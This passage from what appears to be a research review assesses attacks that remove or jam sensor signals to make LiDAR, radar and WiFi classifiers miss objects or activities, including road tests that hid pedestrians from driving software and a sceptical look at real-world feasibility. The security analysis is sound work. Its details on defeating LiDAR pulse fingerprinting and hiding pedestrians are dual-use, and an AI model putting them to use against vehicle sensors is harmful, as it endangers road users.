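The evidence about learned detectors comes from simulation. Cao and colleagues selected 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles from KITTI that a detector normally recognised with high confidence, then deleted a widening slice of points around each. They used Apollo (Baidu's open-source driving software) and PointPillars (a widely used detector). The average confidence for pedestrians fell below the detection threshold when 3 degrees were removed in Apollo and 2 degrees in PointPillars. Hiding a pedestrian completely took 8 degrees, so the detectors failed while part of the pedestrian was still visible.

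The attack also worked on the three tested systems that combine camera and LiDAR data. Without an attack, these systems found between 63 and 80 of the 100 pedestrians. With 8 degrees of LiDAR data removed, they found between 0 and 4, even though the camera image was untouched. Autoware's method, for example, confirms an object only if the camera and LiDAR detections overlap by at least half, so it cannot confirm an object that has no LiDAR points. Some ways of combining sensors therefore discard one sensor's correct detection when the other sensor's data is missing.

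Cao and colleagues also simulated the effect on driving, assuming that the attack removed every point in the sector. The simulated car hit the obstacle even when the attack hid it for only 40% of the journey. What matters is whether the obstacle reappears in time. A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of

d = v² / (2a)

to stop. At 32 km/h, the top speed in the simulation, and with firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, this is about 5.6 metres, before any allowance for reaction time. An attack that fails during the last 5 metres has already done its work.

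### Flooding the receiver

The Physical Removal Attack depends on knowing when the LiDAR will fire next. Newer LiDARs often vary the timing of their pulses at random, or mark each pulse with a simple fingerprint that lets the sensor recognise its own light. Manufacturers added these features to stop LiDARs on nearby vehicles from interfering with each other. Either feature defeats an attacker who has to predict individual pulses.

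Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, examined nine LiDARs and found an attack that works even when the LiDAR randomizes its pulse timing. Their high-frequency removal attack sends pulses more frequently than the LiDAR does, so at least one false pulse arrives during every measurement, whenever it starts. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the scanning pattern.

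The result is disorder because the false pulses bear no fixed relation to the LiDAR's timing. If the attacker sends f pulses per second, the next one arrives after a random wait of at most 1/f seconds. The sensor interprets this wait as the travel time of an echo, so the point moves to a distance

r′ = c · t / 2, with t random between 0 and 1/f,

where c is the speed of light. Each point stays on its original line of sight but lands at a random distance along it. Some land too close or too far away for the sensor to report and vanish, while the rest form noise. Yoshida and colleagues note that the false points are statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones in the cloud itself, which led to a belief that software could do almost nothing with a jammed cloud afterwards. Their own attempt at reconstruction starts from the raw waveform instead.

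This is close to what Hau and colleagues had simulated, except that it moves nearly every point in the sector and can move points forwards as well as backwards.

Sato and colleagues measured the share of points removed within the affected angle on seven of the nine LiDARs. They also repeated the Physical Removal Attack as an independent check on the earlier result.

| LiDAR | Protective feature | Physical Removal Attack | High-frequency removal |
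|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 96.9% | 78.1% |
| VLP-32c | None | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| Horizon | Random timing | Not applicable | 79.9% |
| L515 | Random timing | Not applicable | 91.3% |
| Helios | Random timing | Not applicable | 24.8% |
| OS1-32 | Random timing | Not applicable | 43.8% |
| XT32 | Fingerprint | Not applicable | 2.1% |

On the VLP-16, the Physical Removal Attack worked better than Cao and colleagues had reported, but it worked on neither kind of newer sensor. High-frequency removal worked on most of the newer sensors. The figure for the Helios is low mainly because that LiDAR has an unusually tall field of view. In the central part, where cars and pedestrians appear, it did about as badly as the others. The figure for the OS1-32 is misleadingly high, since the attack affected less than one degree and removed only 28 points. The researchers' laser did not match that sensor's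 uncommon wavelength. The XT32 lost only 113 points because its fingerprint protected it.

Sato and colleagues tested how detectors would respond by simulating the measured losses in 15 scenes with a vehicle up to 14 metres ahead. They counted an attack as successful only if no predicted box overlapped the vehicle, a stricter test than the 70% overlap in the Object Removal Attack experiments. High-frequency removal did about as well as the Physical Removal Attack in most cases. Compared with the unprotected VLP-16, random timing lowered the success rate by 35% on average and fingerprinting by 63%.

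They also ran a physical test with five real vehicles in front of the LiDAR. Apollo's learned detector detected none of them for more than ten seconds. This was a single demonstration at short range with nothing moving, but it goes further than the earlier hardware work because a neural network processed a point cloud from a physically jammed LiDAR.

### Tests on a moving car

Fingerprinting was an effective defense for about a year. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) developed an adaptive version of the attack that concentrates its pulses in the moments when the LiDAR is scanning the target. This requires some knowledge of the scan timing, so the attacker loses part of the simpler version's advantage. Within a 20-degree sector, the adaptive attack removed 96% of the points from an XT32 and all of them from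 an AT128, another LiDAR with fingerprinting. The simpler attack had removed about 20% at best.

A more elaborate fingerprint might stop this attack too, but it would need more pulses for each measurement. Sato and colleagues point out that this raises the laser's average power, which eye-safety limits restrict. LiDAR makers therefore can't simply copy the long cryptographic signatures that protect messages on a network.

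The same researchers then tried both attacks on a car driving along a private road at speeds of up to 60 km/h, with a pedestrian standing beside the lane. They tested the simpler attack on a Horizon LiDAR with its manufacturer's detector, and the adaptive attack on an AT128 with Apollo's PointPillars detector. They made four runs at each speed.

The paper reports how often each attack succeeded and how often the detector found the pedestrian without an attack. To make these easier to compare, the table shows both as the share of missed detections. The attack results are from the runs at 60 km/h.

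| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, no attack | Horizon, simpler attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

The Horizon results are the best physical evidence in this literature. At distances of 20 to 40 metres, the detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and almost never with it. The braking distance at 60 km/h is about 20 metres, so a car that first detected the pedestrian from less than 20 metres away could not stop in time.

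The AT128 results are less convincing, although the attack has a clear effect beyond 50 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the attack may have had no effect there despite its 50% success rate. Within 10 metres, the detector apparently did better under attack, which suggests either that the samples are too small to trust or that successes were counted in some other way.

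The samples are small. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. If the LiDAR scans ten times a second, as many do, four runs give only about 24 scans for each figure in the attack columns. The 96% would then mean that the detector saw the pedestrian in one scan out of 24. The results at other speeds make this figure less likely to be a fluke, since the Horizon's detector missed the pedestrian at least 97% of the time between 20 and 30 metres at every speed from 10 to 50 km/h.

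Finally, Sato and colleagues attacked a small vehicle that Autoware was actually driving. Without the attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. With the attack, it drove into it. The vehicle was moving at no more than 5 km/h, carried an older LiDAR without protective features, and used a detector that groups nearby points by distance instead of a learned one. So a learned detector missed a pedestrian at 60 km/h, and a self-driving vehicle crashed at 5 km/h, but nobody has shown both in the same experiment. (The journal version is Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), in *From Lab to Road*, which also deals with detecting the attacks.)

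### How current detectors cope

Most of the detectors in these experiments are several years old, and newer ones might be better at recognising an object from a few remaining points. *ATLAS*, the benchmark from June 2026, tests this with nine detectors, including some that combine up to 32 successive scans and one that also uses a camera. The test data comes from 195 drives of about 20 seconds each, recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo.

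The attacks in *ATLAS* are simulated. In each attacked scan, the software deletes most of the points in a sector centred on a chosen vehicle, using the removal rates that Sato and colleagues measured on the AT128. An attack succeeds if no predicted box overlaps the vehicle by at least 70%. The percentages count only scans in which the simulated attack fired, so they exclude cases where a real device would have failed to fire.

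The table shows four of the nine detectors. The clean score is a form of average precision on unattacked data. The last column is for the opposite kind of attack, which injects 500 to 1,000 points to imitate a parked vehicle. It shows how often each detector reported the fake vehicle.

| Detector | Clean score | Missed, 90% of points removed | Missed, 97% removed | Missed, 100% removed | Phantom reported |
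|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (one scan) | 65.7 | 77% | 90% | 100% | 32% |
| LoGoNet (with camera) | 68.6 | 68% | 84% | 100% | 37% |
| MSF-8f (8 scans) | 74.4 | 54% | 72% | 99% | 54% |
| PTT (32 scans) | 74.9 | 50% | 68% | 99% | 50% |

*ATLAS* arranges its removal results by the width of the attacked sector, from 10 to 60 degrees, but the share of points removed explains them better. The 97% column comes from the narrowest sector and the 90% column from the widest. PTT missed half the vehicles when 90% of the points were removed and nearly all of them at 100%. The failure at 100% is hardly a flaw in the detectors, since a vehicle that returns no points looks like empty road, and better detectors help only if the attack leaves some points.

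*ATLAS* uses the AT128's rates throughout, which is fairly generous to the attacker. The XT32 lost far fewer points in wide sectors (38% at 60 degrees, compared with 90% for the AT128). *ATLAS* therefore reasonably represents a narrow attack on a vulnerable sensor but probably overstates the effect of a wide attack on a more resistant one.

Using earlier scans gave the detector only limited protection. A version of CenterPoint that combines four scans missed the target about 47% of the time when only the latest scan was attacked. The rate rose to about 90% once all four were attacked, then dropped to about 15% as soon as one clean scan arrived. The detector evidently gives most weight to the latest scan, so any lapse in the attack briefly reveals the object.

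The attack barely lowers ordinary accuracy scores. When it removed every point in the sector, PTT missed the target 99% of the time, but its overall score fell only from 74.9 to 71.4 because it still detected most of the other objects in the scene.

### Blinded, but not steered

The WiFi experiments suggested that an attacker could use missing data to choose a classifier's wrong label, but none of the LiDAR removal experiments shows this. They measured success only by whether the detector missed the object, and none tried to make the detector label a pedestrian as a cyclist, for example, by deleting particular points. The LiDAR attacks are therefore evasion attacks under the definitions in the first section.

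The attacks also caused other wrong outputs, but the attackers did not control them. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, Apollo sometimes attached a vehicle's leftover points to a neighbouring obstacle or split them into several obstacles. Cao and colleagues counted these cases as successful removals because the vehicle was no longer detected. High-frequency removal gives the attacker even less control, since each point lands at a random distance.

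An attacker on the road may only need to hide an object. A fall monitor can output several wrong labels, but a car that detects no object keeps driving. Hau and colleagues argue that hiding an object is more dangerous than faking one, because a fake object may stop the car while a missed one can lead to a fatal collision. The attacker can also choose what disappears by aiming at a particular sector.

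To make a LiDAR detector report a specific false object, an attacker must inject points, which newer sensors make difficult. Sato and colleagues could inject points in a chosen shape on only one of the seven LiDARs they tested, the VLP-16. Random timing and pulse fingerprints prevented it on the newer models, and the VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points always appear in pairs at equal distances. Removal attacks still worked despite these protections because the attacker only has to move the genuine points somewhere else.

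In *ATLAS*, however, the detectors with the best clean scores were generally the best at resisting removal and the worst at resisting injection. The benchmark's explanation is that developers often create extra training examples by pasting vehicles from one recorded scene into another, which may teach a detector to accept objects that appear without the usual shadows and obstructions. *ATLAS* also tested adding a memory of which places should be occupied. This reduced missed vehicles slightly, for instance from 87% to 82% in the widest sector, but increased phantom detections in most tests.

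The LiDAR evidence therefore strengthens the WiFi case that removing signals can hide an event, because it shows the same effect in quite different sensors, usually without any search for a special pattern. It does not support the further claim that the pattern of missing data can generally select a wrong label.

### Radar: drowning an echo or disguising it

Radar sends out radio waves and detects their reflections, so an attacker can hide an object by masking its reflection with noise, without weakening the reflection itself. Many radars compare the energy at each distance with the average at neighbouring distances, and report an object only where the energy exceeds that average by a fixed factor. This rule, called constant false alarm rate detection, stops rain and background clutter from triggering detections everywhere.

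Suppose the factor is 5, an object's echo measures 20 and its neighbours measure 2. The threshold is 10, so the radar reports the object. If a jammer adds 5 units of noise at every distance, the echo rises to 25 and the neighbours to 7, which raises the threshold to 35. The radar no longer reports the object, even though it receives more energy from that direction than before. As with LiDAR's minimum distance, a filter that works well in ordinary conditions removes the object.

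In 2016, Yan, Xu and Liu showed that jamming the radar of a stationary Tesla made the object in front of the car vanish from the driver's display. The result is old and comes from one vehicle, so it provides little evidence about the neural networks that now interpret radar data.

In *TileMask*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2023) attacked such networks by attaching small reflecting objects to a vehicle, so that the detector no longer recognised its radar reflections as a vehicle's. They report that two objects were enough and that an attacker could disguise them as car signs. Passive objects need no synchronisation with the radar and emit no signal for a defender to notice. However, the attacker needs access to the vehicle, whereas a jammer can work from a distance.

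*TileMask* changes the object itself and exploits a weakness in the learned detector, much as an adversarial sticker on a road sign works against a camera. The radar still measures the reflections correctly and loses none of them, so this is not strictly a removal attack. It is good evidence that objects can be hidden from radar, but jamming is closer to the attacks on WiFi and LiDAR.

The table compares the physical evidence for each sensor. It omits the Object Removal Attack, which Hau and colleagues tested only in software.

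| Sensor | What disappears | Why the sensor accepts it | Strongest physical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | Every packet during a gap | The transmitter must wait while the channel is busy, and similar gaps occur naturally | Liu and colleagues obtained the chosen wrong label in about half of the jammed recordings, on four rebuilt systems |
| LiDAR without protective features | The points in a chosen sector | The sensor keeps the strongest echo, and software deletes points that seem too close | Cao and colleagues removed all of a traffic cone's points 83.6% of the time from a car moving at 5 km/h |
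| LiDAR with random timing or fingerprints | The points in a chosen sector, often replaced by noise | Some false pulses still arrive at a moment when the sensor expects an echo | Sato and colleagues made a detector miss a pedestrian 96% to 100% of the time at 20 to 70 metres, from a car moving at 60 km/h |
| Radar, jamming | Echoes that no longer stand out from the noise | The detection threshold rises with the surrounding noise | Yan, Xu and Liu made an object vanish from a stationary Tesla's display |
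| Radar, passive objects | The vehicle's usual pattern of reflections, though no measurement is lost | The altered reflections are genuine | Zhu and colleagues hid a vehicle from a learned detector with two attached objects |

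## The case that the practical danger is overstated

Researchers have made classifiers fail in tests by removing signals, but a sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that the attacks pose much danger outside the laboratory. Most of the evidence for this view comes from security researchers, including some who built the attacks.

### Changes that a real room could produce

A physical attacker has less control than someone who edits a file. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) tried to measure this difference in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi Sensing*. They began with an attacker who can alter the processed WiFi data just before it reaches the classifier. They then required the alterations to resemble what a real WiFi channel could produce, and measured how often the attack still worked.

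The study trained six neural networks on each of three public datasets, all from indoor recordings. Three networks were small, with 29,000 to 82,000 parameters, and three were large, with 227,000 to 11 million. The small networks did nearly as well as the large ones on clean data in most cases.

The main attack changes the data in small steps, guided by the classifier's gradient, within a limit on the total size of the change. The three limits allow changes with 10%, 1% and 0.01% of the signal's energy. In the constrained version, the software adjusts the change after every step by spreading it across neighbouring frequencies, smoothing it over time, and giving it the correlation between antennas found in clean recordings. A further penalty keeps the altered recordings statistically similar to the clean ones.

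The table shows average success rates. The last two columns compare small and large networks across the attacks tested.

| Dataset | Labels | Unconstrained | Constrained | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT-HAR | 7 activities | 57.4% | 0.2% | 42.9% | 35.9% |
| NTU-HAR | 6 activities | 47.6% | 0.2% | 41.7% | 26.9% |
| NTU-HID | 14 people, by their walk | 33.8% | 1.0% | 30.4% | 25.6% |

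The constraints almost eliminated the attack. Even at the loosest limit, the constrained version succeeded at most 5% of the time.

Attackers who lacked a copy of the classifier also did badly in most cases. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes designed changes on one network and tried them on another, again with the loosest limit and counting any wrong label as a success. The attacks worked 16% of the time between large networks and 10% to 16% of the time between a small network and a large one, depending on the direction. They worked 83% of the time between small networks, but the three small networks shared the component that compresses the recording, which probably explains much of why the attacks carried over. A real attacker could not count on having a network so closely related to the victim's.

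However, the near-zero results don't show that the attack is physically impossible. The penalty for statistical differences makes an attack harder to notice, but an attacker could physically produce a change that looks unusual. In a separate test, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes looked for a single change that would work on many recordings. It succeeded 48.3% of the time without constraints, 22.4% when it had to preserve the natural correlations, and 0.8% when they also averaged out details specific to individual recordings. This test did not use the similarity penalty and accepted any wrong label, so its results aren't directly comparable with the near-zero ones. They still suggest that many attacks can succeed when they only have to preserve the natural correlations. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes state as an assumption that their constraints filter out attacks that are impossible in a real channel.

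They also did not test removal. They list jamming and packet dropping among the threats to WiFi sensing, but their experiments only alter values. If every row of a recording has about the same energy and missing rows become zeros, their loosest limit corresponds to deleting 10% of the rows. The random jamming attack by Liu and colleagues probably deletes about 31%. Smoothing over time would also blur the sharp edges of a gap. A gap therefore counts as unrealistic under these rules, yet Liu and colleagues found gaps in more than half of their normal recordings. The results are a good reason to distrust success rates from edited files, but they provide little evidence about jamming.

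### How much of the effect is plain disruption?

The highest success rates for WiFi jamming come from untargeted attacks, and a sceptic can argue that these only show a classifier stops working when its data is bad enough. In its worst room, Liu and colleagues' rebuilt WiFall system fell from 98.5% accuracy to 26.2%, giving the attack a success rate of 72.3 points. The remaining accuracy is close to the 25% expected from random guessing among WiFall's four labels if each activity were equally common.

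The table makes the same comparison for all four systems, using the highest success rates that an attacker with an ordinary network card reached in the main tests. Three of the systems fell to about the level of guessing. The last column shows the success rate of an attack that only reduces the system to guessing.

| System | Accuracy from guessing | Accuracy under attack | Highest success rate | Success rate if the system only guesses |
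|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFall | 25.0% | 26.2% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| STFT | 16.7% | 15.7% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| SignFi | 10.0% | 10.6% | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| WiLSTM | 16.7% | 44.7% | 52.6% | 80.6% |

The attack's success rate is 15 points higher against SignFi than against WiFall, mostly because SignFi has more labels, not because it is more vulnerable. A random guess among ten hand signs is right less often than one among four activities. Only WiLSTM clearly kept some of its ability to recognise behaviour.

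On this view the attack resembles unplugging the equipment, which also stops a monitor from working and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The harm depends on what the system does when it can't recognise anything. Disruption is much less useful against a system that refuses access unless it recognises someone. Liu and colleagues also jammed a system that identifies people from WiFi signals. Random jamming roughly quadrupled the share of unauthorised attempts it accepted, from 2.4% to 10.0%, but the system still rejected nine in ten.

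A fall monitor has the opposite default, since it stays silent unless it recognises a fall. WiFall's average accuracy of about 25% under jamming could come from different behaviours. If it guessed evenly among its four labels, it would miss 75% of falls and report a fall for a quarter of all other movements, which the people relying on it would soon notice. If it labelled every jammed recording "sitting down", it would miss every fall and raise no false alarms. The published averages therefore neither support nor rule out the comparison with an unplugged monitor.

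The targeted attacks are harder to explain as disruption, because they produced the attacker's chosen label more often than random gaps did. The clearest example is WiLSTM when the attacker used the network card. Random gaps would have produced any particular wrong label about 11% of the time on average, while masks designed for one label produced it in up to 51.0% of recordings. The comparison is rough because these figures are the highest from different series of tests, but the gap is too large for general confusion to be a likely explanation. The sceptic's point still holds for the headline untargeted rates of 80% or more, which mainly measure how much the attack disrupts the system.

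### Position, timing and line of sight

A removal attack also has requirements that its success rate does not reflect. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024), a survey of 19 physical attacks on LiDAR perception, notes that the attacker must know roughly where the target object is and synchronise the attack with the vehicle's sensor. Both are harder on real roads, where vehicles and pedestrians move and other objects block the view. Of the nine LiDARs the survey compares, five of the six newer models use random pulse timing, and none of the three older ones do.

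Hardware tests have weakened the argument that these attacks are impractical because they must match the sensor's timing. High-frequency removal works against LiDAR without doing so. Pulse fingerprints largely stopped it, but in 2025 an adaptive attack got past them using some knowledge of the scan. Timing is still an obstacle with some sensors, but random timing alone no longer offers much protection.

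The argument about position has held up better. In the 2025 road tests, a detector missed a pedestrian on nearly every scan as the car approached at 60 km/h, so the attack can work on a moving sensor. But the pedestrian stood still at a spot beside the lane that the researchers had chosen. On a public street, an attacker would have to keep hiding a person who may turn or stop without warning, and a passing lorry would block the laser. Published success rates for stationary targets probably overstate how often an attack would succeed there.

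Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OBJVANISH*, also consider LiDAR spoofing difficult because it takes special equipment and expertise. As an alternative that needs no laser, they looked for combinations of a pedestrian and ordinary objects, such as boxes and umbrellas, that LiDAR detectors fail to recognise. In three simulated scenes, six detectors found between 76% and 96% of ordinary pedestrians but only 10% to 38% of those combined with objects. The effect varied considerably with distance. Li and colleagues report that combinations chosen by their method also evaded detectors in physical tests.

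This is not a removal attack, because the sensor still measures the person and the object, but it does affect the argument about difficulty. If simpler methods can hide a pedestrian, fewer attackers have a reason to use a laser, so removal adds less danger. But the difficulty of laser attacks is then weak evidence that the detector is safe.

For WiFi, distance and walls mattered much less than one might expect. Liu and colleagues moved the attacking device from 3 to 28 metres away from the victim's transmitter in 5-metre steps, and distance had little effect on either kind of attack. WiLSTM's results varied under the untargeted attack but showed no trend.

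Walls also made little difference in tests with the attacking device 8 metres away. The thickest obstacle was 28 centimetres of concrete, with the device in the next room.

Distance and walls affect the attack only once they weaken the jamming signal to below the transmitter's threshold. The tests stopped at 28 metres, before the signal became that weak, so the attack can work from farther away. The results do not apply to an attack that distorts the signal, because a wall would change the distortion.

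Timing remains a difficulty for targeted WiFi attacks. The masks tolerate up to 50 milliseconds of delay, but Liu and colleagues describe this as the time the jamming equipment and signal need after the attacker has detected the movement. If detection took another 100 milliseconds, that alone would delay the mask by ten packets at 100 packets per second, twice the delay it was designed to tolerate.

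For the best results, the attacker also needs a copy of the setting. Liu and colleagues argue that the layout is easy to learn in public places such as hospitals and nursing homes. This may be true, but they ran their own experiments in rooms they controlled, with volunteers who moved on request between the transmitter and the receiver. The untargeted attack avoids both problems because it can run continuously and needs no knowledge of the room. This makes it the easiest attack to carry out, but it also looks the most like plain disruption.

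### Whether simulated interference is realistic

Recording real interference takes time and requires permission to transmit it, so many researchers simulate it by adding random noise to clean CSI. If H is the clean value at one frequency and N is the noise, the simulated value is

H′ = H + N.

*CSI Simulation* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula can be badly wrong. It works for the raw signal at the antenna, but a receiver processes the signal before it estimates the channel. For example, automatic gain control reduces the receiver's amplification when the incoming signal gets stronger. It acts on the useful signal and the interference together, so the effect is closer to multiplication than addition.

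For example, if the clean signal has an amplitude of 10 and interference quadruples the total power, the total amplitude would double to 20 with fixed amplification, because amplitude is proportional to the square root of power. An ideal gain control would halve the amplification, which keeps the total at 10 but reduces the part that describes the room from 10 to 5. A simulation that only adds noise leaves that part at 10 and overestimates the change in the total.

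To test the effect, Bouferroum and colleagues made clean and jammed recordings with six receivers in two indoor settings. They set the simulated noise to match the average power difference between the clean and jammed recordings, which should have favoured the simulation. They measured how far the simulated amplitudes would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of the real ones. At the highest jamming level in the controlled room, this distance was 3.09 for added noise and 0.39 for a model they had calibrated on real recordings. The model learns how the amplitudes at each frequency change and restores the natural relationships between frequencies and over time.

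The errors seriously affected jamming detectors. The study trained five types of classifier to distinguish jammed from clean recordings, tested them on real data, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random jammed recording as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Jammed data used for training | Average AUC |
|---|---|
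| Real recordings | 0.967 |
| Calibrated simulation | 0.904 |
| Added noise | 0.522 |

Three of the five classifiers trained with added noise did worse than guessing. Bouferroum and colleagues explain that the simulation overestimates how much the amplitude shifts, so the classifiers learn a boundary in the wrong place and can reverse their decisions on real data.

Simulating an attack with added noise exaggerates the change in the CSI, and so may also exaggerate the damage to the classifier. This partly supports the view that the practical danger is overstated. However, the same error can make a defence look better than it is, since a jamming detector that works in simulation may be almost useless against real interference.

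When the researchers calibrated the model on some receivers and applied it to one they had left out, its overall error rose to 5.82, compared with 1.11 to 1.27 when they calibrated it separately for each receiver. They attribute this to differences in the total power that reaches each position. An attacker who practises distorting signals in a similar room may therefore get a different distortion in the victim's room.

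This evidence has little bearing on missing packets, because Bouferroum and colleagues studied packets that the receiver decoded despite the interference, whereas the jamming attack by Liu and colleagues stops packets from being sent. The attacker does search for a mask in simulation, but the simulation only deletes rows and leaves the others unchanged. It should be fairly accurate, because the transmitter sends the remaining packets when it senses that the channel is free, and there is little interference then to affect the gain control. The reported success rates come from real jamming over the air, so they already include the effect of any errors in the simulated masks.

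## Does search without gradients carry over from one sensor to another?

The genetic algorithm that found masks for WiFi jamming needs only candidates and their scores, so in principle an attacker could use it to look for gaps in any sensor's data. Whether this works in practice depends on the kind of transfer. There are at least five kinds, and an attack can succeed at one and fail at the rest. A mask designed on stored recordings of falls may work on the next fall, on a classifier that the attacker never had a copy of, in a room where the attacker has never made a recording, or against another WiFi application, such as one that identifies people. The search method may also work on a different sensor, even though the WiFi masks themselves would be useless there.

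### New recordings

People don't repeat a movement exactly, so every targeted attack over the air also tests the mask on new recordings. Liu and colleagues searched for masks on stored recordings, then jammed the signal while volunteers performed the movements again. The classifier gave the chosen label about half the time, so a mask can work on recordings other than those used to find it.

It is less clear why. The score adds up results over many recordings, which should favour masks that don't depend on the details of any one recording, but Liu and colleagues don't report how well a mask designed on a single recording works. They also don't say whether they jammed the same people whose recordings they had used in the search. If they did, the success rate could be lower with strangers, who would usually be a real attacker's targets.

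### New models

To test transfer between models, Liu and colleagues trained a second classifier for each of their four systems and tested it on their existing jammed recordings. The table gives the results for the attacker with an ordinary network card. The last column repeats the upper limit on how often random gaps could produce the chosen label.

| System | Classifier used in the search | New classifier | Highest targeted rate before | Rate on the new classifier | Ceiling for random gaps |
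|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFall | Random forest, 100 trees | Random forest, 50 trees | 55.2% | 50.6% | 33.3% |
| STFT | Logistic regression, one label against the rest | Logistic regression, all labels at once | 54.5% | 42.0% | 20.0% |
| SignFi | Convolutional network, 4 layers | Convolutional network, 5 layers | 47.5% | 30.8% | 11.1% |
| WiLSTM | Recurrent network reading in both directions | Recurrent network reading forwards only | 51.0% | 37.2% | 20.0% |

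All four rates are well above the ceiling, so the masks probably still steered the new classifiers toward the attacker's label and didn't just confuse them. The rate fell most on SignFi, but the attacker's label still came up nearly three times as often as random gaps could produce it on average.

But the new classifiers were very similar to the old ones. A random forest of 50 trees works the same way as one of 100, and both may well have been trained on the same recordings. A harder test would be to use masks found with a random forest against a neural network. Liu and colleagues claim in one passage that the attacker doesn't need to know what type of classifier the victim uses, but these results don't support that.

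They also write that the rates for WiFall, STFT and WiLSTM fell by only about 7%, which is hard to match with their own figures. Measured from the highest rates in the table, the drops were 4.6, 12.5 and 13.8 percentage points, or about 10 on average. With the second kind of transmitter, they were 8.2, 6.4 and 12.2 points. Perhaps they measured the drop from average rates that they did not print. The success rates on the new classifiers are more informative than the stated drop.

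Other WiFi results suggest that whether an attack transfers depends heavily on how similar the models are. The changes that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes designed to fool one network usually failed on another, except among small networks that shared a component. Those attacks changed values rather than removing rows, so the result may not apply to masks. Still, it is a reason to expect little from a mask when the attacker has guessed the wrong type of classifier.

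*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) provides a second test, on LiDAR. It looked for the parts of an object that a detector relies on most. It divided the LiDAR's view into slices one degree wide, then deleted or displaced the points in only the most important slices. The study ran entirely in software, on recorded driving data.

You et al. found the important slices with Integrated Gradients, a method for estimating how much each input contributes to a model's output. The method moves the object's points in 25 steps from a common starting position to their real positions, computes at each step how strongly the detector's output responds to each point, and adds up the results. They then combined the results from thousands of scenes into a single map of a typical car, seen from above. To attack a new car, the software lays the map over it and picks the slices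 with the highest totals.

The next table shows how many cars 5 to 8 metres away vanished when the attack changed 30 slices. SECOND, like PointPillars, is a widely used detector.

| Detector used to make the map | Cars hidden from SECOND | Cars hidden from PointPillars |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 88.1% | 97.6% |
| PointPillars | 94.8% | 98.9% |
| Both | 95.3% | 99.4% |

The PointPillars map worked better on SECOND than SECOND's own map did. You et al. suggest that the maps capture weaknesses the two detectors share. A simpler explanation is that the maps mostly show where a car's points are. LiDAR records points only from the near sides of a car, so some slices contain far more points than others, and losing those slices would make any detector less accurate. The attack transfers under either explanation, but under the second, the attacker hardly needs a detector to run the search on.

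### New rooms

Liu and colleagues worked in three rooms but averaged their targeted rates over all three. They report no test of a mask designed in one room and used in another. This is a serious gap because their attacker has to train the surrogate in one room and attack in another.

The search might carry over, because a gap of a given length hides the same part of a fall in any room and the remaining rows keep their true values. The walls therefore do not affect a mask the way they affect a distorted signal. But the search also relies on the surrogate, which depends on the room where it was trained, so it might not carry over.

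Kortz and colleagues built a copy of a victim's WiFi sensing system in a different room, with the same types of device in the same layout. The victim's classifier recognised 92.0% of genuine recordings from its own room, but only 46.7% of those from the copy. A surrogate trained in the wrong room may therefore respond to quite different features from the victim's classifier, and a mask tuned to it could easily fail.

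Their own attack uses a programmable reflecting panel to imitate an activity that is not taking place, such as clapping in an empty room, rather than to remove a signal. They call the result a physical deepfake. One version of the attacker prepared everything in the copy and then moved the panel to the victim's room. Another used an extra antenna inside the victim's room to estimate what the victim's receiver would pick up. The table shows how often the victim's classifier gave the intended label. With five activities, guessing would be right 20% of the time. For the last column, the researchers played the same panel settings in a random order, which destroys the pattern of movement.

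| Attacker prepares in | Attacker's genuine recordings | Fabricated events | Fabricated events, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy in another room | 46.7% | 34.0% | 20.7% |
| The victim's room | 90.7% | 58.0% | 19.3% |

The attack from another room was only modestly better than guessing, and its success rate had a standard deviation of 13.4 points across the five rounds of testing, about as large as its advantage over chance. Most of the loss seems to come from the target recordings rather than the panel, since the classifier failed to recognise more than half of the real activities the attacker was trying to imitate.

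For LiDAR on a car, a new set of streets is the equivalent of a new room. You et al. made one map from each of two public collections of driving data, KITTI and nuScenes, and attacked PointPillars with 20 slices. On nuScenes, the KITTI map hid 96.6% of cars and the nuScenes map hid 96.0%. On KITTI, the nuScenes map hid 83.8% and the KITTI map hid 88.4%. This test is cleaner than the one between detectors because, within each collection, the researchers used the same pool of scenes to make the maps and to test them. Cars look much the same everywhere, whereas a radio channel depends on every wall and piece of furniture, so good transfer between streets is weak evidence of good transfer between flats.

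### New uses of WiFi

Liu and colleagues tried their jamming on one other WiFi application, a user authentication system called WiPIN that identifies people by how their bodies affect a WiFi signal. Random gaps raised the share of unauthorised attempts that WiPIN accepted from 2.4% to 10.0%.

This is roughly as expected, since the transmitter waits for a free channel however the software later uses the measurements. It supports the claim that jamming can disturb other kinds of WiFi sensing, but it does not test the search, because the gaps were random. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could record a legitimate user and then look for masks that let someone else pass as that user. They also expect the attack to work on WiFi-based localisation. They tested neither idea.

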